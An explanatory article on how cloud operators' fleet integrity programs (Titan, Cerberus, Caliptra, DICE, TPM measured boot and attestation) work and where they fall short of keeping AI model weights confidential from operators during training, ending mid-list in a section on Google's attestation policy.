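# Hyperscaler Fleet Integrity Programs and Confidential AI Training Clusters

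## What a training cluster holds and who can reach it

Large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, own far more servers than their staff could inspect by hand. Microsoft says its Azure cloud has millions of servers and grows by thousands every day. These companies so rely on fleet integrity programs, which automatically check that every machine is genuine and runs approved firmware and software before it receives any work. Their purpose is to let the operator trust its own machines. The operator is the organization that runs the data center and decides which software its machines may boot.

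A confidential training cluster is a set of connected machines that train an AI model while keeping its weights unreadable to the cluster's operator. It serves the weight owner, the party whose model is being trained, which may be a customer of the operator or the operator itself. The cluster needs much of what a fleet integrity program already provides, but it also needs more, because a machine can pass every integrity check and still leave the weights open to its administrators.

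### The weights and where they sit

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and that determine how it responds to any input. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), singled them out because they concentrate nearly everything that went into a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can skip that expense. RAND estimated that running the model would then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief might also infer the model's architecture from the structure of the weights.

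A cluster also holds other secrets, including training data, source code and traces of the lab's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats know-how separately because an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. Protecting a machine's memory does not prevent that kind of disclosure.

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips built for this arithmetic) run a batch of examples through the model and compute a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error. Software called the optimizer then updates the weights. Widely used optimizers store two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Engineers usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small changes aren't lost to rounding. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot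 from which the run can resume after a failure.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. For a hypothetical model of one trillion, the arithmetic is simple:

| Data | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
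| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer values at 32 bits each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Checkpoint (32-bit copy plus optimizer values) | 12 | 12 TB |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |

The last row matters most to a thief, who doesn't need the optimizer values unless they plan to continue training the model. RAND noted that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, and advised defenders to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary inside a data center, can transfer half a terabyte in 40 seconds.

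During a training run, the weights are stored in four kinds of places. One is accelerator memory, where they are always readable because the chips compute on them. If each accelerator has 200 GB of memory, the working weights and training state fill 70 accelerators, not counting gradients and intermediate results. A large run uses thousands of accelerators, so many copies of the weights exist at once.

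Host memory is the ordinary memory of the server that the accelerators plug into. Weights usually pass through it when a run starts or resumes and when the software writes a checkpoint. Some training software also stores optimizer values there to save space on the accelerators.

The links between chips and between machines also carry weights. When engineers split a model across many chips, the chips exchange gradients and often pieces of the weights at every training step, over dedicated connections within a rack and through network interface cards (NICs) between racks. Gradients need protection too, because someone who has one full checkpoint and records every later gradient can in principle recompute the later weights.

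Storage holds the checkpoints, often many from the same run. Operators routinely encrypt stored data, but this protects it only while it is on disk. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as files that "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that large models need.

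Without special protection, the weights are unencrypted almost everywhere outside storage. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that during inference, the running of a finished model, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) or a person with physical access can read weights from host memory and from the interconnect. Ordinary training exposes the weights in the same places and on additional links.

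*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising the layout of weights in GPU memory, is right that weights are harder for an outsider to steal during training than after deployment. During training they keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a deployed model sits unchanged on many rented machines. That advantage is smaller against the people who manage the clusters, and checkpoints do not change once written. Weights also don't always stay in the cluster. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep them on their own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to shrink.

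### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that a machine runs only what someone approved for it. Confidentiality means that a named party cannot read the data. The party must be named because a disk may be unreadable to a thief but readable to the administrator of the server it came from.

Suppose an operator approves an operating system that lets its administrators log in and copy any part of memory. A server that boots exactly that system has full integrity, but an administrator can still copy the weights without changing anything an integrity check would catch.

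In a typical integrity claim, Microsoft says that before a server joins the Azure fleet, the company verifies that nobody has changed the components of the server's startup sequence, maliciously or accidentally, in the supply chain or during maintenance. This is useful because altered startup code could steal weights for an outsider. But the check compares the server with what Microsoft approved, and does not affect what the approved software lets Microsoft do.

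Confidentiality and integrity are still connected. RAND's 2024 report is about theft and puts the integrity of models outside its scope. Yet it recommends frequently comparing security software with a trusted reference copy, because encryption doesn't protect data once tampered software holds the key.

Five terms recur in any account of how these checks work.

- A **root of trust** is a small, protected piece of hardware whose keys and measurements the other checks depend on. Google's Titan chip is one, and Microsoft has a counterpart in Project Cerberus.
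- A **measurement** is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, which the machine records before the code runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out different if even one bit of the input differs.
- **Attestation** is signed evidence of what a device is and what it booted, which the device sends to someone who checks it.
- The **verifier** is the party or service that checks this evidence and decides whether to accept it.
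- A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's own administrator software cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that debugging features are off inside it, and that it can produce its own attestation.

Of these, only the TEE keeps data confidential from the host. Attestation lets a remote verifier confirm that the TEE is genuine and identify the code running in it. Using attested TEEs to protect data during processing is called confidential computing, and recent NVIDIA GPUs support it.

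### Who might take the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and graded attackers from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An attacker's position matters as much as their skill when judging a training cluster's security.

An outside intruder must first gain access through a software flaw or a stolen login. Google noted in a 2024 description of its Titanium server security hardware that such attackers commonly begin by taking over the account of a real employee or contractor. The intruder must then move the data out past the operator's defenses, which is harder because the weights are so large. For its fourth security level, RAND proposed hardware that limits all output from the place where weights are stored to perhaps 5 percent of their size per year. For 2 TB of weights, that limit is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes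 per second, and even the 4-bit version would take five years to leak.

A supplier can attack a machine before it arrives. Google's list of threats includes malicious firmware that a compromised manufacturer installs at the factory or someone adds in transit. Fleet integrity programs address this attacker most directly, because altered firmware produces a measurement that doesn't match the expected one.

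A rogue employee may already have access to the cluster. Technicians have good reason to open machines for repair, and Google considers that a dishonest one might freeze a memory module and carry it out with its contents intact, plug in hostile hardware, or tap a network cable. Engineers who debug and maintain software can reach the same data through their logins, without opening a machine. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. The standard remedy is to require a second person's approval for any sensitive action, so that no single account is enough to carry it out.

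That remedy fails when the operator acts as an organization. Its management can supply both approvals, sign a new software image, replace the cable that limits output, or instruct a technician to do openly what a rogue one would do in secret. It might do so for commercial advantage, under government pressure, or under a court order. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the order for 20 million user chats that the New York Times obtained in its copyright suit against OpenAI. That order covered chats rather than weights, but a court can order a company to produce what the company can read. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warned that organizations will find defense significantly harder where intelligence services use state power at home.

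Promises about "operator access" often don't distinguish between access by a rogue employee and access the company itself authorizes. Google writes that its TEEs isolate customer workloads from its administrative access, which would cover both. A few lines later, it describes the benefit as insulation from "unintended Google personnel access", which fits the rogue employee better than the company.

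### Rented machines and owned machines

When a lab rents another company's machines, the operator is a separate organization with its own interests. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined the security of its training supercomputers, and Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarizes the design, which uses access controls, separated networks and managed storage for secrets, all on Microsoft Azure. OpenAI was the weight owner and Microsoft the operator. These controls restrain intruders and OpenAI's own staff, but they run on hardware, firmware and a hypervisor that belong to Microsoft. Azure Entra ID, the service that checks logins, is also a Microsoft product.

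A company that trains on its own fleet, as Google does, both owns the weights and operates the cluster. "The operator" then means the company's own administrators, and the aim is to prevent any of them, alone or in a small group, from reading the weights. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner might go further and keep the weights isolated, out of its own direct reach, from the start of training. Legal compulsion also works differently, because a court can address the weight owner directly instead of going through a separate operator.

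A tenant can run the verifier itself or appoint an outsider to run it, but a company using its own fleet has to keep the verifier, and the list of measurements it accepts, out of reach of the administrators the check is meant to restrain.

A lab can keep its hardware both in its own facilities and in partners' data centers. OpenAI said it planned to do this with the accelerators it would design with the chipmaker Broadcom.

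### Who has asked for protection in use

In May 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators that can attest to their authenticity, weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, and keys tied to particular chips, so that only the GPUs of authorized parties could decrypt a model. It also wanted protection from the infrastructure provider, specifying that "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians" must not be able to reach the weights, though this wording does not rule out access by staff the provider has authorized.

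RAND's report of the same month made confidential computing part of its fourth security level, SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. It set three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU TEEs at the time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses. RAND wrote the last condition with inference in mind. Training has to output weights because checkpoints consist of them, so the condition for training must instead be that weights leave the TEE only when encrypted under a key the operator cannot obtain.

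The most detailed current version is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft of requirements for RAND's highest level. Its goal is for labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft explicitly covers training and requires every system that touches a protected model's weights to be in an isolated "Weight Enclave". Accelerators there must be able to block the host from their memory regardless of what software it runs, encrypt all traffic between chips, and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the server's main processor for isolation, and vendors exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to press chipmakers now because new hardware features take years to develop.

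Experts outside that group agree to some extent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among the field's priorities. However, the sources of these demands overlap. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, supplied one of the RAND report's authors, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Anthropic, and employs several of the 2026 ranking's authors. Staff from Pattern Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft. The agreement is real, but it comes from a fairly small circle, some of whom sell security services.

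Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. RAND's list first calls for confidential computing one level above SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

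## How a machine proves its identity and what it booted

Before other machines in a data center accept traffic from a new server, the operator needs evidence that it bought that server and that the server started with approved firmware and software. At Google, that evidence is a credential, made up of a private key and a certificate, that the server can unlock only after an approved boot. The process behind this credential begins in the factory that makes the server's security chip.

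### An identity from the factory

Google first designed its Titan security chip, a low-power microcontroller, in 2014 and now puts it on the boards of servers, network equipment and other devices. Google's document *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes how each chip gets its identity. An automated handler processes new chips in a closed room with no people inside. The handler carries another Titan chip, called the Scribe, which loads provisioning firmware into each new chip. The new chip verifies the firmware with a public key in its read-only memory and then runs it.

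1. The new chip draws a random number from its own hardware generator and burns it into its fuses, which are permanent. This number is the device secret, and all the chip's later keys derive from it. The Scribe never receives it.
2. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and writes the public key into a record, the personalization manifest. A key built into the logic of this chip design authenticates the manifest.
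3. The Scribe signs the manifest with its own key, and Google stores the result in a registry.

When a server later joins the production network, Google's systems look up the public key of its Titan chip in the registry. A counterfeit chip can generate a key pair, but its public key won't be in the registry.

An attacker with a working Scribe could register counterfeits, so Google restricts the Scribes too. Staff register each Scribe's signing key at an in-person ceremony. The Scribe holds the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, and at every restart it must fetch an encrypted copy that no other chip can decrypt. A stolen Scribe therefore has no signing key. Customers cannot check any of this and have to rely on Google's account.

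*Google's Titan* (McLellan, 2018), a report on a talk by a Google engineer, describes six life-cycle states for the Titan chip. The chip blows fuses at each change of state so that it cannot go back. A development chip can never become a production chip. If Google sends a production chip for failure analysis, the chip regains its test functions but permanently loses its production ones.

### How DICE makes a key depend on code

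A fixed device key is enough to identify a chip, but malicious firmware on a genuine chip could use the same key to sign a false report. The remedy is to make the key depend on the firmware as well. Titan did this in a way of Google's own, and the industry has since standardized a similar pattern under the name DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this formula:

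CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. UDS, the unique device secret, is a random number like the one in Titan's fuses. FMC, the first measured code, is the first to run after the DICE engine. CDI, the compound device identifier, is a secret despite its name. Manufacturers may instead use a hash with a secret key, HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)), which protects the UDS better.

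After a reset, the engine hashes the first code and combines the hash with the device secret to produce the CDI. It then locks the device secret in hardware until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory before giving the code the CDI and control of the machine. Malware that replaces the first code has a different hash, so it receives a different CDI. It can't compute the original CDI because the device secret is locked before the malware runs.

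To make this useful to a verifier, the device derives a key pair from the CDI and signs a certificate for it with another key, derived from the device secret. The certificate lists the code's measurements. A verifier that already recognizes the device can follow the certificates from the device to its firmware. The firmware can extend the chain by repeating the calculation for the next layer, using its own CDI in place of the device secret.

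The measurement doesn't cover the engine. The standard lets a manufacturer update the engine through a secure process, and such an update doesn't normally change the CDI. A verifier must therefore trust the manufacturer's update process without evidence from the device.

A second difficulty is that every legitimate patch changes the CDI, so data the device encrypted with the old CDI becomes unreadable. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed design for implementers, solves this by computing two secrets. One depends on the exact code and is used for attestation. The other is used for encryption and depends on inputs that change less often, such as the authority that signs the code and whether the device is in debug mode. But an old release with a known flaw has the same signing authority as its replacement, so an attacker who reinstalled it would get the same encryption secret.

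Keys that depend on the firmware version close this gap. Titan's firmware carries a security version number, which Google raises when a release fixes a vulnerability. In its May 2024 account of boot integrity enforcement, Google explains that firmware of version X can obtain the chip's keys for version X and every earlier version, but not for X+1.

A chain of hashes is one simple way to build such a scheme, though Titan's circuitry may work differently. The hardware derives a key K5 from the device secret, then computes K4 = H(K5), K3 = H(K4) and so on. Version 4 of the firmware receives K4 and can hash it to get K3, but it would have to reverse the hash to get K5. If version 4 turns out to have a serious flaw, Google releases version 5 and encrypts new secrets under K5. An attacker can still reinstall version 4, because its signature remains valid, but that firmware can't decrypt the new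 secrets.

### What happens at power-on

When the server powers on, Titan starts first and keeps the main processor in reset, so the processor can't run any instructions. Titan sits between the processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's boot firmware, and can read every byte before the processor does.

When the Titan chip starts, permanent code in it tests the chip's memory, verifies the signature on Titan's own firmware, and mixes that firmware's identity into the key hierarchy, much as DICE does. McLellan reported that the chip stores two copies of this firmware and freezes if neither has a valid signature. Titan's firmware then verifies the signature on the processor's boot firmware before letting the processor start. Google calls this first-instruction integrity because it can identify the code on the machine from the first instruction. Google can also tell which patches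 to the processor's microcode loaded before that instruction.

Verified boot, also called secure boot, blocks any startup code that lacks an approved signature. It establishes that someone with the right key once signed the code. Several releases may pass this check, including some with flaws that the operator has since fixed. To identify the exact release a machine started, the operator also needs measured boot, in which each layer records a measurement of the next before handing over control.

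### How measurements accumulate

Software that runs later in the boot must not be able to rewrite the record. Most servers therefore keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardized security chip with a set of special registers. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, software cannot set these registers directly. It can only send the chip a measurement, which the chip folds into the existing value:

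new register = H(old register || measurement)

Real hash values are dozens of digits long, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The two boots differ only in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Layer measured | Register, approved boot | Register, changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
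| Boot firmware (measurement 412) | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader (305) | 189 | 189 |
| Kernel (768 approved, 150 changed) | 091 | 473 |
| Startup settings (220) | 857 | 531 |

The registers match until the kernel step and differ from then on, even though the startup settings are the same. The order of the steps also affects the register's value. If the bootloader and the approved kernel swapped places, the register would hold 869 instead of 091 after those two steps.

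The changed kernel can't avoid its own entry, because the bootloader measured it before it ran. It could try to record one more measurement that brings the register back to 857. This is easy with the toy function, where a measurement of 140 would work. With a real hash function, the attacker would have to find an input that produces one particular output, which no one can do in practice.

A register value doesn't reveal what went into it, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. The verifier recomputes the register value from the log and compares it with the value the security chip signed. The log needs no protection of its own, because any missing, altered or reordered entry produces a different value. To stop a machine from resending an old report, the verifier sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in the signed report.

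### Sealing a credential to a boot policy

Google uses measurements to decide whether a machine can use its credential. Each production machine has a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a server without a working credential can't take part in its cluster. The server stores its private key as a sealed credential, which stays encrypted until the root of trust has confirmed an approved boot. Google's May 2024 account describes the sealing in five steps.

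1. Google's machine automation starts a software update on the server and passes the intended versions to the credential service.
2. The credential service asks Titan for a sealing key with a policy attached. Titan will use this key only if the machine boots the intended software.
3. The service compares the policy on the returned key with the versions that the automation requested. If they match, it issues the machine a certified credential.
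4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
5. The machine stores the encrypted credential on disk for Titan to decrypt at later boots.

The third step relies on the factory registration. Titan backs its signatures with its device key and includes its firmware version, so the credential service can verify that the policy came from a genuine chip with current firmware.

At the next boot, Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the kernel or hypervisor, and that layer measures the applications. If every measurement fits the policy, the operating system receives its credential and the server can start work. Google calls this implicit attestation. The server doesn't need to send a report to each machine it contacts, because its ability to use the credential is evidence of an approved boot. An attacker who copies the encrypted credential to another server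 can't decrypt it there, because each Titan has its own sealing keys.

Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in kernel A, which runs across the fleet. Google builds a corrected kernel B, distributes it, and issues each machine a new credential whose policy requires B. It also revokes the old credentials.

| Kernel the machine boots | Old credential, sealed to A | New credential, sealed to B |
|---|---|---|
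| A | Unlocks, but Google has revoked it | Stays encrypted |
| B | Stays encrypted | Unlocks and works |

The revocation stops a machine that never updated from continuing with its old credential, and the new policy stops it from obtaining a fresh one while still running A. The machine therefore receives no jobs or user data until it boots B. Such machines drop out of the cluster by themselves and automated repair takes over, so Google doesn't have to find them one by one.

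The same procedure removes flawed boot firmware. A flaw in Titan's own firmware is harder to handle because Titan enforces the policy. In that case, Google relies on the versioned keys. It encrypts new credentials under the corrected version's key, which the flawed firmware can't obtain.

The sealing policy covers only what happened at boot, so an intruder who takes over kernel B while it is running can use the credential that B has already unlocked. The policy also doesn't prevent a physical attack that Google considers, in which an attacker taps the connection between Titan and the processor to catch the decrypted credential.

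### Microsoft's Cerberus and the supply chain

Microsoft's counterpart to Titan is Cerberus. According to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, the company contributed the design in 2017 to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs. Each Cerberus chip has its own cryptographic identity, which it proves with a chain of certificates ending at a Microsoft certificate authority. A verifier that trusts this authority can confirm that the chip is a Cerberus chip that Microsoft recognizes.

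Cerberus checks firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of the versions that Microsoft has authorized. According to Microsoft, Cerberus can measure firmware on the host, on peripherals such as the network interface card, and on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board for remote management and repair. The BMC's firmware needs checking because the BMC has privileged connections for collecting debugging data from the processors. An attacker who controls that firmware may be able to bypass the operating system's defenses.

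Microsoft says that Cerberus protects firmware from malicious insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware. If an administrator installs altered firmware, its measurement won't match the manifest. Cerberus doesn't protect against firmware that Microsoft itself has approved.

A valid certificate also doesn't show that the chip is on the right motherboard. Microsoft's Project Odyssey addresses this by tracking chips from the factory floor. Suppliers upload a signed list of chip identities to a database, and Microsoft and its suppliers can verify those identities at each stage as the parts become servers and then racks. Further checks follow when the racks reach the data center. Each server then goes through attestation before it joins production and periodically afterward, which should reveal whether someone has since swapped the motherboard.

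Anyone who can edit the database could add a record for a counterfeit chip. Microsoft protects the records with Azure confidential ledger, a tamper-evident store that only accepts additions. Microsoft says this reduces the risk from its own highly privileged operators, a rare case of a fleet program protecting its reference data from the people who run the fleet. However, the ledger only reveals tampering after it happens, and it doesn't verify that a supplier's original list was accurate.

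### Azure's Host Attestation Service

Cerberus passes its results to the Host Attestation Service, the verifier that decides whether a server may join the Azure fleet. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the service as running in a locked-down environment inside each Azure cluster. A server sends the service a compliance statement based on its boot log, and the service compares the statement with an attestation policy that defines the acceptable state. The TPM's registers make the log hard to forge, for the reasons given in the toy example.

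Some of the Host Attestation Service's checks cover Secure Boot, the standard form of verified boot on servers, which depends on two lists and two keys. The first list names trusted signers and software. The second names software that the operator has revoked, and it takes priority. A key enrollment key authorizes changes to the lists, and a platform key authorizes changing the enrollment key or turning Secure Boot off. The service checks the lists and keys and confirms that Secure Boot is active. If it checked only that Secure Boot was active, an attacker could add their own signing key to the trusted list and still pass.

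The service also confirms that the machine booted with debugging disabled, because a debugger can give unrestricted access to memory. It checks for a code integrity policy as well, which specifies the drivers and other privileged programs that may run after startup. Violations of this policy trigger an alert to Microsoft's security team.

An Azure server that passes attestation receives credentials that only it can unlock, and only when its TPM registers hold the expected values. It uses these credentials to obtain further permissions. Azure's procedure differs from Google's mainly in where the decision takes place. Google writes the acceptable state into the credential's policy, which Titan applies at each boot. Azure sends the evidence to a separate service, which examines the log before issuing credentials. Azure's procedure requires the service to be available, but it leaves a detailed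 log that investigators can search for the component that changed.

Google sends a noncompliant machine to automated repair. When a server fails attestation, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident, and staff must finish a full analysis before it can rejoin the fleet. Microsoft treats the failure as a possible attack, whereas Google's account mostly concerns machines that need an update.

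### References taken on first use

The Google and Azure checks both require knowing in advance what measurements an approved machine should produce. Large operators can know this because they build or sign much of their own firmware. An operator that buys servers from several vendors may have no trustworthy list of expected measurements.

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, software for setting up and managing data center servers, takes a simpler approach. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* explains that the controller assumes a machine is initially uncompromised and uses its first measurements as the reference, or "golden", values for later boots. NVIDIA calls this "trust on first use". The assumption covers only the software, and to prove the machine's identity, the TPM must still answer a challenge and present a certificate from an authority that the operator has installed.

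By default, an administrator must approve a first report before it becomes a reference. The controller then groups machines by manufacturer, product name and firmware version, and machines of the same type share references. If the first server of a type arrived with altered firmware, the shared reference includes the alteration, and an unaltered server of that type will fail to match until someone approves it separately.

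NVIDIA's example boot log, taken from a Dell machine, records that Secure Boot and a protection against devices reading memory directly were both off. If an administrator approved this log with all its registers, later boots would pass only with the same insecure settings. Azure's service would reject the machine, because its policy requires Secure Boot regardless of the machine's earlier state.

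Administrators can weaken the check further by comparing only some registers, since others change so often that every update would need approval. They can also tell the controller to approve every report permanently. NVIDIA gives a command that does this for four registers, two of which held only a separator marker in the Dell log, and warns that the command doesn't enforce particular values.

The method is more useful for detecting change. The controller repeats the check when a customer returns a server, so it can catch changes the customer made to the boot path. If a server fails the check, the controller withholds the certificates that the server's management software needs for further communication, and the software retries once a minute for up to ten years. The check does not cover the processors on smart network cards, which have no TPM.

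How much a weight owner can trust an approved first state depends on the evidence behind the approval. An operator could load software that copies weights, approve the resulting measurements, and then truthfully report that the machine has not changed since. An owner who wants to know more than whether the machine has changed needs reference values from a source other than the machine or its operator.

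### Why Caliptra sits inside the processor package

Titan, Cerberus and most TPMs are separate chips, connected to the processor by wires on the circuit board. Someone with reasonable skill and access to the board can attach an interposer, a device that reads or changes what passes over those wires. The security chip might then measure approved firmware while the processor loads something else.

Caliptra removes that gap by putting the root of trust on the same silicon as the processor it measures. It is an open-source circuit design that Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established in 2022 for chipmakers to build into processors, GPUs, network chips and storage controllers. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), which publishes the specification. An attacker can still interfere with the chip from outside, for instance by disturbing its power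 supply. The design includes defenses against this, but the specification does not cover attacks that open the package.

The first version of Caliptra provided identity and measurement but relied on other components to recover from damaged firmware. CHIPS Alliance reasoned that moving recovery into the package would gain little, because someone with physical access can always prevent it, wherever the function sits. Google uses both Caliptra and Titan, a separate chip on the motherboard. In Google's September 2024 overview of server hardware, Caliptra measures individual processors, while Titan continues to control the boot firmware and revoke old code.

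Caliptra's keys show the DICE pattern at full length. Each one depends on everything that determined the one before it.

| Key | What it adds | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | Device secret from manufacturing | The chip's vendor |
| Local device identity | Random values that the owner burns in | Initial device identity |
| First firmware key | Hash of the first firmware, debug state, owner's key | Local device identity |
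| Runtime firmware key | Hash of the runtime firmware | First firmware key |

The local identity protects against theft of the device secret in the supply chain. An attacker who extracts that secret before delivery can impersonate the chip under its initial identity. When the buyer burns in new random values, the chip gets a local identity that the attacker can't compute. This works only if the buyer registers the new identity through a process the attacker can't intercept, then refuses any other local identity for that device. It doesn't help if the attacker gets the secrets after the new values are in place, for example while the device is away for repair.

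The debug state belongs in the measurement because some debugging features let an operator read a tenant's data in unencrypted registers. A verifier can check the state in the certificate and reject a chip whose debugging is unlocked. Caliptra also erases its own secrets when it enters the debug-unlocked state.

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. The owner is whoever controls the device, usually the operator, so the second signature lets the operator block firmware it hasn't approved but doesn't give a tenant that power. To prevent rollback to old releases, Caliptra stores a minimum version number in fuses and won't run anything lower, even with valid signatures. Titan's versioned keys are less strict, since old firmware can still start but can't read newer secrets.

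Cloud operators sometimes update firmware without restarting a machine. Suppose one chip goes from version A to B to C this way, another goes straight from A to C, and B later proves vulnerable. Both chips now run C, but malicious code could have entered the first one while it ran B. Caliptra therefore keeps one set of registers for the current firmware and another for the whole sequence since power-on. Version B cannot erase its own entry, so a verifier can replay the log and tell that the first chip ran B.

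### What has changed since the 2024 descriptions

Google's account of credential sealing dates from May 2024, when the company was still developing a way to combine Caliptra with TPMs to defend against interposers. By January 2025 it reported that newer Titan installations used roots of trust inside the processor package for this purpose. It had also contributed to a revision of the TPM standard that lets other manufacturers' chips attest to their own firmware versions, as Titan does. Microsoft's descriptions of Cerberus and the Host Attestation Service are undated.

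Caliptra has changed more, with version 1.0 released in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. Version 2.0 added the option of a larger subsystem that also handles secure updates and recovery. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), an October post on a Microsoft blog, describes encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The signature methods matter for boot security because an attacker with a quantum computer able to break today's signatures could forge approval for malicious firmware. Version 2.1 also manages keys for self-encrypting storage drives.

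Azure's newer servers hold more of their keys locally. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) describes a Microsoft chip that keeps cryptographic keys in a dedicated vault. Microsoft was installing the chip in all new Azure servers in 2025. Servers previously used the network to reach such vaults in central clusters.

Google is preparing a successor to the original Titan called OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust whose design outsiders can inspect and test. *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first chips were on sale in Chromebooks, with boot signatures designed to resist quantum attack. Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centers later in 2026 and had begun work on a second generation that would extend this resistance to attestation. Servers usually stay in use for years, so Google's credential service will probably have to recognize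 several generations of chips at once.

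## How network cards and other components are checked before work is scheduled

A server that boots an approved kernel can still have altered firmware in its network card. The main processor's boot log wouldn't reveal the change, because the card has its own processor and loads its own firmware. The same is true of the BMC, the storage drives and the accelerators.

An attacker who controls one of these components can do serious damage. Everything the server sends or receives over the network passes through the NIC. The NIC can also read and write host memory directly unless the server restricts it, as can many other cards on PCIe, the bus that connects them to the main processor. The BMC lets administrators reconfigure a server and install firmware even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that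 the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centers and developed nine working exploits.

A single card may need more than one check. NVIDIA's BlueField, for example, is a NIC with its own Arm processors and BMC. According to NVIDIA, one root of trust stores measurements of the Arm and network parts, and another stores measurements of the BMC.

Google increasingly uses machines with several roots of trust, each covering part of the machine. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) gives the example of a server where one root of trust measures what the main processor booted and another measures what a smart NIC booted. Google engineers introduced the attestation system at a 2021 conference. *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* (Andersen, 2021) lists its main goals as recovering from firmware vulnerabilities at scale and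 reusing the same engineering work across many kinds of device.

### Google's attestation policy

The check starts from a hardware model, a record of the roots of trust that a particular machine should contain. Google creates this record when staff assemble or repair the machine. Fleet management software, which Google calls the control plane, updates the record when technicians swap or upgrade parts. The control plane also tracks which software each machine should run and which root of trust should measure that software.

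The control plane uses these records to generate an attestation policy for that one machine, then signs the policy and writes it to the machine's storage. It repeats this whenever the intended hardware or software changes. The policy has six fields for each root of trust and two for the machine as a whole.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity root certificate | The authority that must stand behind the device's certificates | Excludes counterfeits |
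| Hardware identity | The unique identity of one particular chip | Excludes genuine parts that don't belong in this machine |
| Firmware identity | The version that the root of trust itself should run | Excludes a root of trust with flawed or altered firmware |
| Measurement expectations | The expected value for each boot stage that the root of trust reports | Excludes altered or outdated code on the processor it measures |
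| Identifier | A name for the root of trust | Distinguishes it from the machine's other roots of trust |
| Location link | The part's physical position in the machine | Directs automated repair to the right part |
| Revocation serial number (whole machine) | A number unique to this policy | Lets Google cancel the policy |
| Signature (whole machine) | The control plane's signature | Excludes forged policies |

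The firmware identity covers the root of trust's own firmware, and the measurement expectations cover the other code that this firmware reports on. The verifier needs the firmware's version before it can rely on those reports.

### The challenge and the comparison

Google runs the check at several points while managing a machine, including just before it schedules work there. The job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, acts as the verifier for that pre-scheduling check.

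1. The scheduler fetches the policy from the machine, verifies its signature, and confirms that Google hasn't revoked it.
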